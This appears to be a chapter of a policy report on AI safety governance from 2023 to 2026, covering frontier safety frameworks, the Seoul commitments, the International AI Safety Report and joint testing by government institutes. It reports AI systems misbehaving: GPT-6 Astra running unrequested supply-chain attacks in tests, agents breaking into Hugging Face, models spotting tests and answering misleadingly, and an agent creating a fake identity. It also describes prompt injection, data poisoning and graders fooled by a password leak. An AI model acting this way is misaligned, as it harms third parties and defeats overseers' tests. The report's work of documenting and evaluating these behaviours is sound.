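OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows what the remaining parts of the promise require in practice. The April 2025 version sets two levels for hacking ability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if, with tools but without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

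OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, because a model that dangerous could do harm inside the company or if stolen. The 2025 version called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can override.

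All the elements of the Seoul text are there in some form, including a threshold, safeguards, a procedure and, on paper, a halt. The definitions are more concrete than most, but they don't specify how many well-defended systems count as "many". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted measurable thresholds and a duty to notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

Models reached both levels in 2026. In February OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking,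 and on 3 September it began releasing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out much of this sequence.

The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI tested for a specific danger, announced the result against its own interest, and interrupted work, which must have been expensive. The framework wasn't the only reason for caution, since OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating, but restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

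Releasing the model is consistent with the Seoul text, which allows a company to go ahead if it judges that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. The decision therefore depends on the safeguards and on who judges them. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's screening programs switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on), although nobody had asked it to and the targets were out of bounds. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The experiment did not measure how often the screening fails, but it shows how much OpenAI is relying on it.

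The timing of tests is another weakness. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI indicated that outsiders had finished testing a model only after it had been widely used inside the company. If a threshold requires safeguards during development, the model has to be tested before such use begins. Later in the autumn, OpenAI went further than it had with Astra and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in safety tests. This is the closest any signatory has come to keeping the final Seoul promise, at least on deployment.

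### The ministers and shared thresholds

A common standard is the obvious remedy when every company can point to a competitor with lower standards, and governments said in Seoul that they would help produce one. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is a non-binding declaration by the EU and ministers of 27 countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

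China took part in the ministers' meetings but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). It had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. Brazil, another Bletchley signatory, did not join the statement either.

The ministers were more specific than their predecessors at Bletchley. They named two kinds of AI ability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define these abilities and to identify the thresholds at which the risks would be severe without mitigation, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

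That summit ended without a joint proposal, and none has been made public since. The undertaking remains at the first stage, "agreed". The leaders' separate statement on safety science, by contrast, led to a network of government testing institutes.

Some of the work moved to industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which addresses when a model's abilities in biology call for extra scrutiny or safeguards. The paper can help members compare methods, but it can't bind companies outside the association.

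One understandable reason governments did not get further is that a precise threshold for biological weapons would describe what a dangerous model can do, which is the same secrecy problem that joint testing faces. The NSA's hacking benchmark, an official threshold of this kind, is classified. Governments could still have published something less precise, such as an agreed list of abilities that should trigger outside testing. The Seoul statement came close to being such a list.

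### Which parts became law

Lawmakers have turned some of the companies' promises into duties. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, which is similar to the companies' promise to stop. The code is voluntary, but the Act is binding and allows fines on these providers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

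Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way. The three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) have taken no public position on the code.

In the United States, the duties come from state law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers their internal use of models, and it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has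 also passed a law, SB 315.

California's approach unintentionally gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments, because a company can't be fined for breaking a promise to pause that it has deleted, and a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one. However, the Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the European and American deadlines approached. The law seems more reliable at getting companies to write more down than at making their promises firmer.

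US federal AI policy has stayed voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reported.

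All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. The accord fills a gap by adding the outside auditor, which the Seoul text lacks. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks, seven of the 12 companies got zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. But the accord's reported contents concern how a company supervises itself and do not include a level of risk at which it must stop.

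Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well they had kept them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum each scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. Most signatories of the Seoul commitments are Forum members, so they may well do much of what they have promised, though an independent audit would be better evidence of this than the fact that they signed.

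### The charge of false reassurance

Critics can now make a strong case that the Seoul commitments reassured people more than they should have. Governments presented them as a historic first. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, and the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Two years later, eight signatories had no adequate framework by METR's last count, the median framework had scored 18%, and the leading companies had loosened the promise that mattered most in an emergency. Axios concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place.

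Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international review of AI safety research, welcomed the companies' safety commitments in 2024 as a step forward that would need regulation alongside it, Computer Weekly reported. The EU and California later adopted regulation that drew on the companies' frameworks, so the pledge did not replace law there. Written promises also let outsiders see when a company retreats from them. Reviewers could identify what Anthropic had given up in February 2026 because the company had published the earlier version of its framework.

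This reply is convincing for testing and disclosure, where the law now requires some of what companies once volunteered. It is weaker on the promise to stop, because no law in force outside the EU's code includes that promise, and the main consequence so far for companies that weakened it has been bad grades from an advocacy group.

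## The International AI Safety Report, 2023–2026

Government testing and company frameworks both depend on some shared view of what AI can do and how dangerous it is. At Bletchley, governments agreed to back an independent report on these questions, the International AI Safety Report. It has since had three editions and two shorter updates, published roughly on schedule. The United States is the only government that has stopped supporting it, and there is little evidence that the others have changed policy because of it.

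### How the report works

After the summit, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to chair what it then called the "State of the Science" report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, decides the scope, and has the final say on the wording.

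Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each of the 30 countries invited to Bletchley could nominate one member, and the UN, the EU and later the OECD also have seats. Some nominees are academics, such as China's Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others are officials, such as Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. The panel comments on drafts, as do the senior advisers, campaign groups and AI companies. The writers then decide which changes to make, so no government or company has a veto.

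UK AISI says the report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI report skips that step, so it is much faster to produce, but no government has agreed to its contents. Each edition includes a disclaimer saying so.

If the panel cannot agree on a point, Bengio decides. Members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim edition had a section headed "Differing views", but the contents lists of the two later editions do not include it. Most of the disagreement now appears in the main text, which describes how expert opinion is divided.

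The writers are not allowed to recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments with very different ideas about regulation to support the same document. The writers still influence policy through what they choose to cover. For example, when they explain that several layers of safeguards work better than one, most readers will understand this as advice to use several.

### What changed between editions

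The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. It had 75 contributors and covered only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It found no strong evidence that existing systems could help someone make a biological weapon, since the few available studies did not show a clear advantage over searching the internet. Experts broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, but disagreed about how plausible it was in future. The report also concluded that attackers could usually get round a model's safeguards with "low to moderate effort".

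By the first full edition, in January 2025, the number of contributors had grown to 96 and there was new evidence on biological risk. In new experiments, a general-purpose system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than human experts with internet access, and one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) added that much of the relevant research is classified, which makes a full assessment difficult. The consensus about existing systems and loss of control had not changed, but the report noted modest progress towards the abilities that loss of control would require, such as programming and evading human oversight. Some experts considered loss of control implausible within the next several years, others thought it likely, and a third group gave it a modest probability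 but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so great.

This edition was out of date before it appeared, because OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model after the writing had finished on 5 December 2024. Bengio added a note saying that o3 had done far better than earlier models on several of the hardest tests, including one of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had thought out of reach. He asked readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments.

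The team responded by publishing "key updates" between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025 and covered new AI abilities and their risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra protection against misuse in biology and related fields. Anthropic and OpenAI had no proof that their models were dangerous but could not rule it out. In one study, language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A few other studies found that models could sometimes detect that they were being tested and give misleading answers, although nearly all of this evidence came from laboratories.

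The second update, in November, covered safeguards. Skilled attackers given ten attempts at a "prompt injection", an input designed to get round a model's safeguards, still succeeded about half the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the success rate had been falling, though the figures come from AI developers. They also cited research in which 250 malicious documents hidden in a model's training data were enough to make it misbehave in response to particular prompts.

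The second full edition was published on 3 February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which it defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. But models now more commonly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release, which weakens the evidence for the conclusion about loss of control. Safeguards had improved, though users could still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

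By 2026, developers could no longer confidently say, as they could in 2024, that their models would not help novices build biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report did not conclude that AI now enables novices to build such weapons, and it remained hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would stop them.

### The evidence dilemma

The main problem running through the International AI Safety Report is what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI develops quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may be too late to prevent harm.

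The invented figures from the first section give a rough idea of what timely evidence would be worth. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard. The expected loss is 12.7 with the incident channel and 13 with the halt, so a government that has to choose without knowing more would narrowly prefer the channel. A government that knew the answer in advance would choose the channel if alignment were easy, for a loss of 1, and the halt if it were hard, for a loss of 20:

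0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7

Knowing the answer would cut the expected loss by 6 units, or nearly half. No report can provide certainty, so the real gain would be smaller, and there would be none if the evidence arrived after the decision.

Because the channel is low-regret, a government has no reason to wait for better evidence before setting it up. The dilemma matters most for the halt and for less drastic rules that are still expensive.

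The 2025 edition identified two partial solutions. Governments and companies can agree in advance on measures that take effect when particular evidence appears, which is the idea behind the Seoul thresholds. They can also require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Both rely on tests, which are less reliable when models recognise them. Waiting may not help much, because more testing of the same kind would not necessarily produce stronger evidence. Companies also have commercial reasons not to share what they know.

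### Who backed the 2026 edition

A press release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), described the new edition as "backed by" a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The nominees came from the UN, the EU, the OECD and 29 countries. Nine of the countries are in Europe (Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine) and nine are in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea). The others are Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico in the Americas, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa, and Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East.

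The same 29 countries and the United States backed the 2025 edition. It came out nine days after President Trump took office, so the previous administration had overseen nearly all of the American contribution. Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the American government had commented on drafts of the new edition but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether the government objected to the content or was withdrawing from international arrangements, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

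The withdrawal had little effect on the report's content. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other American universities helped write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed it. The larger loss is political, because the US government no longer supports the report, and it is best placed to act on the findings since most of the leading developers are American. China did not join the Bletchley testing statement or the Seoul ministerial statement, but it has had a nominee on the panel for all three editions.

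### Whether governments use it

Governments have promoted the report. Panel members are supposed to share its findings at home, and the Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the first full edition and lists the Australians who contributed. The editions were timed to precede the summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, singled out model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in his foreword as practical ways to reduce severe failures.

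It is much harder to find a law or a budget that a government changed because of the report. The European and Californian rules on safety frameworks took shape while the first editions were appearing, and some of their drafters had probably read the report. But those rules drew on the companies' own frameworks, and the 2026 edition describes the legal changes but does not attribute them to the report. Such influence is difficult to trace anyway, because officials who rely on a summary of the evidence don't need to cite it.

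The clearest sign of influence is at the United Nations, whose own scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports its warning that governments need evidence to regulate AI well but may get clear evidence only when it is "too late to act on it". This is essentially the evidence dilemma, though Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which helps explain the similarity.

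The report has therefore reached the third stage of adoption (in use), in the narrow sense that the team keeps producing it. An outsider can easily check that an edition appeared and who wrote it. Whether the report changes government decisions matters more, but nobody appears to track this systematically.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the report is too slow. The 2026 edition used evidence published before December 2025, including an AI agent's discovery of 77% of the vulnerabilities in a hacking competition. The Mythos model's discoveries followed in April, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. In September, Bengio concluded in the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed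 it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

This does not strictly refute February's conclusion about loss of control, because OpenAI did stop its agents, so there was a way to regain control. The UN panel's definition is looser and requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. Still, a minister who had read only the February summary would have been poorly prepared for July. The key updates address part of this problem, and the report came out two months after its evidence cutoff, which is quick compared with the several years an IPCC assessment takes. It may still be the best overview available to governments without a testing institute of their own.

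Critics can also object to how the report's writers are chosen. Bengio, who has warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity's survival, selects them and has the final say. Several work at organisations that specialise in severe risks, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. The field is also small. Malcolm Murray, who helped SaferAI score the companies' frameworks, led a chapter of the 2026 edition, as did Ben Bucknall, lead author of the study of cooperation between rivals. Because of this overlap, agreement between the report and those studies is weaker confirmation than it seems.

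Bengio has included people who disagree with him. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI should be treated as a normal technology. Narayanan has been involved in all three editions and Kapoor in the last two. The team publishes every contributor's name and marks references from AI companies with an asterisk. These measures let readers see possible bias, but Bengio, as chair, still controls the text.

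A third complaint is about emphasis. The 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the 2026 edition largely left them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the writers believe the evidence is thinnest and careful analysis most useful. They expected the UN panel to cover the wider effects. People who care mainly about harms that are already happening may reasonably see this as a demotion of those harms.

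All three editions also focus on risks and, as they acknowledge, do not give a full account of benefits. The report therefore offers little help to a government that is deciding on a costly measure such as a halt and needs to estimate the benefits that would be delayed.

### Funding and future

Britain provides most of the visible support. Its science and technology department gave operational support for the first report, according to the UK government's announcement, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, which does not give the cost. The secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the copyright, but anyone may reuse the text under an open licence.

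In January 2025 Britain said it would run the secretariat until governments agreed on "a suitable long-term international home", and that Bengio would remain chair for that year. When the next edition came out in February 2026, he was still chair and the same two institutes were still running the secretariat. The 2024 rules had called for a plan beyond that year, but they did not guarantee further editions or money for them. The report's future therefore still depends largely on whether one government is willing to host it.

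The question is more pressing because the UN panel plans a more comprehensive report in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. But the panel devoted its first thematic brief, in September, to loss of control, one of the subjects the 2026 report had kept.

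## The network of AI safety institutes, 2024–2026

The International AI Safety Report summarises tests run by others, and running such tests is the job of the AI safety institutes. In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Union formed a network to compare their testing methods. Its members have since published the results of three joint testing exercises and a first set of guidance for testers. This work is useful but more modest than what the founders described. In December 2025, the members removed "safety" from the network's name.

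### From Seoul to San Francisco

The idea for the network dates from the Seoul summit, where leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the non-binding *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) on 21 May 2024. The UK government published it. The leaders wanted to build a network of "key partners" and make their testing methods compatible. They also listed steps they might take, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together, but did not commit to any of them.

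The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement, but Kenya filled the last of the ten initial places, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the American think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy are represented indirectly through the EU.

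Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* pointed out that China was the most notable absentee, since it had attended the Bletchley summit. In February 2025, Chinese research institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. India, also outside the network, announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 that relies on universities and other research bodies.

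The United States was the network's first chair. The members agreed to work on safety research, testing practice, common ways of interpreting test results, and wider inclusion, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as fake images, a total that seems to count only the first year of a four-year South Korean commitment. The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. In their joint statement as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they raised the possibility of assessing risks together, but their published exercises have been about how to test.

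### One model, three scores

The members had already tested a model together before the San Francisco meeting. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. One test consisted of school maths problems, and the other tested reading comprehension, with some questions the text could not answer, to see whether the model would make up answers. The members knew that both tests were probably too easy to tell leading models apart, but they wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same score.

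They did not, as the figures in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* show.

| Score (%) | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before correction | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Maths, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths scores came from software settings. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. After exchanging code and transcripts, the teams found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer from the model's text. A correct answer can be marked wrong if the limit cuts it off or the program extracts the wrong text. Singapore's score rose by more than six points once the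 teams had dealt with these differences.

The teams could not correct the reading gap in the same way, because nobody had made a mistake. The American team had spent extra time on its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two had given it basic instructions. The teams concluded that testers should document such choices and report how scores vary with them.

Gaps of this size would matter a great deal for the risk thresholds that governments discussed in Seoul. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored 90% on the maths test, Llama would have been exempt under Singapore's first run but not under the American one. For a dangerous ability, the highest score usually matters most, because an attacker will also experiment with better instructions. A tester who makes little effort can therefore clear a model that a more persistent tester would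 flag.

The teams suggested that testers agree in advance on their methods and on how to report negative results. The American institute also ran a third test, in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English, which may explain part of the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Safeguards in ten languages

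The second exercise, which Singapore led in the months before February 2025, tested models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

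On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not disclose which model was which. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In its own tests, Japan's institute found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

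The exercise also examined the use of another language model to grade answers, which is common because reading thousands of them is slow. The grader's judgments differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. It often erred by passing unacceptable answers. On one set of Japanese prompts, it passed 40 of the 81 answers from the first model that reviewers had judged unacceptable, and 19 of 30 from the second. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted.

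Many of these errors occurred because a model gave a warning followed by harmful advice, and the grader counted only the warning. In a French test, the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012". The grader marked this as a successful refusal.

Canada's reviewer pointed out that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* did not work as a copyright test under Canadian law, because the poem had been out of copyright there since 2016. Accurate translation is not enough when a test depends on laws or cultural assumptions that differ between countries.

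### Testing agents

In their third exercise, published in July 2025, the members turned to testing AI agents. They used two grading models instead of one and hid the graders' verdicts from the human reviewers, who had been able to see them in the second round. Reviewers now recorded details such as whether the tested model had invented facts or contradicted itself, as well as whether its answer was acceptable.

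Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports that two agents each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages. These were the languages of the second round, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. The agents could use simulated tools, such as a program for reading files. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the right response was to refuse. In others the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third type was vague, and a careful agent would ask a question before acting.

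Depending on the language, one agent passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks and the other 14% to 35%, much lower than many chat test scores in the previous round. Agents also failed if they refused an innocent request or could not work the tools, so the low scores do not measure danger alone. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks ended in some failure of execution. An incompetent agent could therefore score about the same as a malicious-looking one. As agents improve, they may complete some harmful tasks, such as fraud, that they now bungle.

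Some agents appeared to realise they were in a simulation. One created a fake identity and applied for a social security number while calling the task an "exercise". Seah and colleagues advised testers to make tools more realistic to reduce this problem. The International AI Safety Report later identified the problem as a growing weakness of tests generally. The grading models were also less reliable with agents than with chat. They disagreed with reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average.

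Britain led the other half, on hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on two public sets of hacking tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They first checked that their set-ups matched, then each varied different settings, such as the randomness of a model's output or the number of attempts it had. One model got worse as randomness increased, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on a task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no more successes. Agents ran into bugs in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their ability. The institutes recommended a quick trial to choose settings for each model, a generous limit on length, and a check that every task is solvable.

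These are small studies, and the fraud and leakage results come from a single run per model and language. They are mainly useful for showing testers where scores go wrong. There is some sign that others use them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks, links to the report on the second exercise.

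The United States helped to lead the first exercise but is not among the listed participants in the other two.

### Vancouver, San Diego and the new name

The network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside a major machine-learning conference. The United States sent a representative, but the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not list Kenya among the attendees. Australia and Canada presented a research agenda they had led on AI-generated content, which had been one of the themes of the San Francisco meeting.

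The American institute hosted the next meeting, in San Diego in December. There the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Officials said the new name reflected "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep up with AI, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same.

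The San Diego workshops led to a list of agreed principles in February 2026, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for example, that testers should decide what they want to find out before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state how uncertain the results are, and present headline findings that policymakers can understand. They also agreed that testers should consider different languages and cultures, which evidence from the second exercise supported.

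They left five questions open. The first was whether a test should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. The others were what testers should do first when money and staff are short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, as opposed to the model inside it. Institutes later took up several of these questions in separate essays. France's institute proposed starting with the decision that a test is meant to inform, and first running tests that need few resources to see whether a deeper one is justified.

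In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and published their first detailed guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for independent testers who use existing tests that a computer can grade. Testers should first define the ability to be measured, then find a public test of it that is neither too easy nor too hard, and then check whether the model may have seen the questions in training. They should also compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

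The guidance addresses the problem behind the three reading scores of 2024. Grading should always follow the same rules for every model. Instructions may differ when testers want to find out the most a model can do, because an instruction that suits one model may suit another badly. Testers should record each change and its effect.

The members excluded tests of safeguards, agents and a model's tendency to behave in certain ways from the document. They also left out studies of whether AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, and the interpretation of results. These topics include most of what worried governments at Bletchley. The members may address them in later guidance and plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The ten members do not appear to have announced another meeting or a change of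 membership since July.

### Retreat or focus

The network changed its name after two national institutes had changed theirs. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* describes that change as a sign of the institute's focus on national security. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary instructed it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards.

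Britain's testing changed less than its institute's new name suggests. The institute tested models' abilities in biology and hacking both before and after the renaming. Its 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra also measured how often the model attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack, which concerns control over AI as much as national security.

The change went further in the United States, where CAISI still tested models at home but its international aims became more openly national. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents CAISI's work in the network as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". When the network launched in 2024, NIST described it as a way to address pressing safety problems and avoid a patchwork of rules. CAISI still has considerable influence over the network's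 methods, since the July guidance builds on a NIST draft.

Other members, including Canada and Singapore, still have institutes with "safety" in their names, and Australia contributed to the guidance through its own AI safety institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

The network's new name can be read as a sign that governments were backing away from safety, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The documents give this reading some support. In 2024 the members agreed to work towards a shared scientific basis for risk assessments, but by 2026 they could not agree on whether tests should use risk models at all. They now justify their work largely on the grounds that it creates trust, which helps businesses and governments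 adopt AI.

The other reading is that the members chose the part of the work they could do together. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* described a move towards rigorous and comparable evaluation. Measurement is also easier to defend in Washington, where the administration had already removed "safety" from its institute's name. Without the United States, the network would have lacked the country where most leading developers are based.

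The second reading fits the joint exercises better, because they had been about measurement from the start. The first exercise used school maths, and no member dropped any of the network's existing work in December 2025. The first reading fits the network's ambitions better, because the Seoul statement mentioned monitoring incidents and sharing information about models, and the network's published work since then has included neither.

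### What the network cannot do

The network cannot order a test. Its founding texts are statements of intent, so a member that ignores the guidance breaks no obligation, and members have no procedure for settling disagreements about a model. The guidance is addressed to independent testers, and nobody reports publicly whether the members' own institutes follow it. The network has therefore reached the third stage of adoption, use, but not the fourth.

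Membership in the network does not give an institute access to confidential models. Companies grant access to particular governments, and an institute cannot pass it on to other members without the company's consent. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test that involved only the American and British institutes. In September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold models from Britain, Britain was the network's coordinator, but that role gave it no right to see them.

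Another concern is that shared knowledge about testing could help rivals. The July guidance advises testers who want to find the limits of what a model can do to adjust their prompts until it refuses less often. Someone looking for harmful answers could use the same advice. Detailed tests of dangerous abilities are more sensitive still, because their contents can be dangerous.

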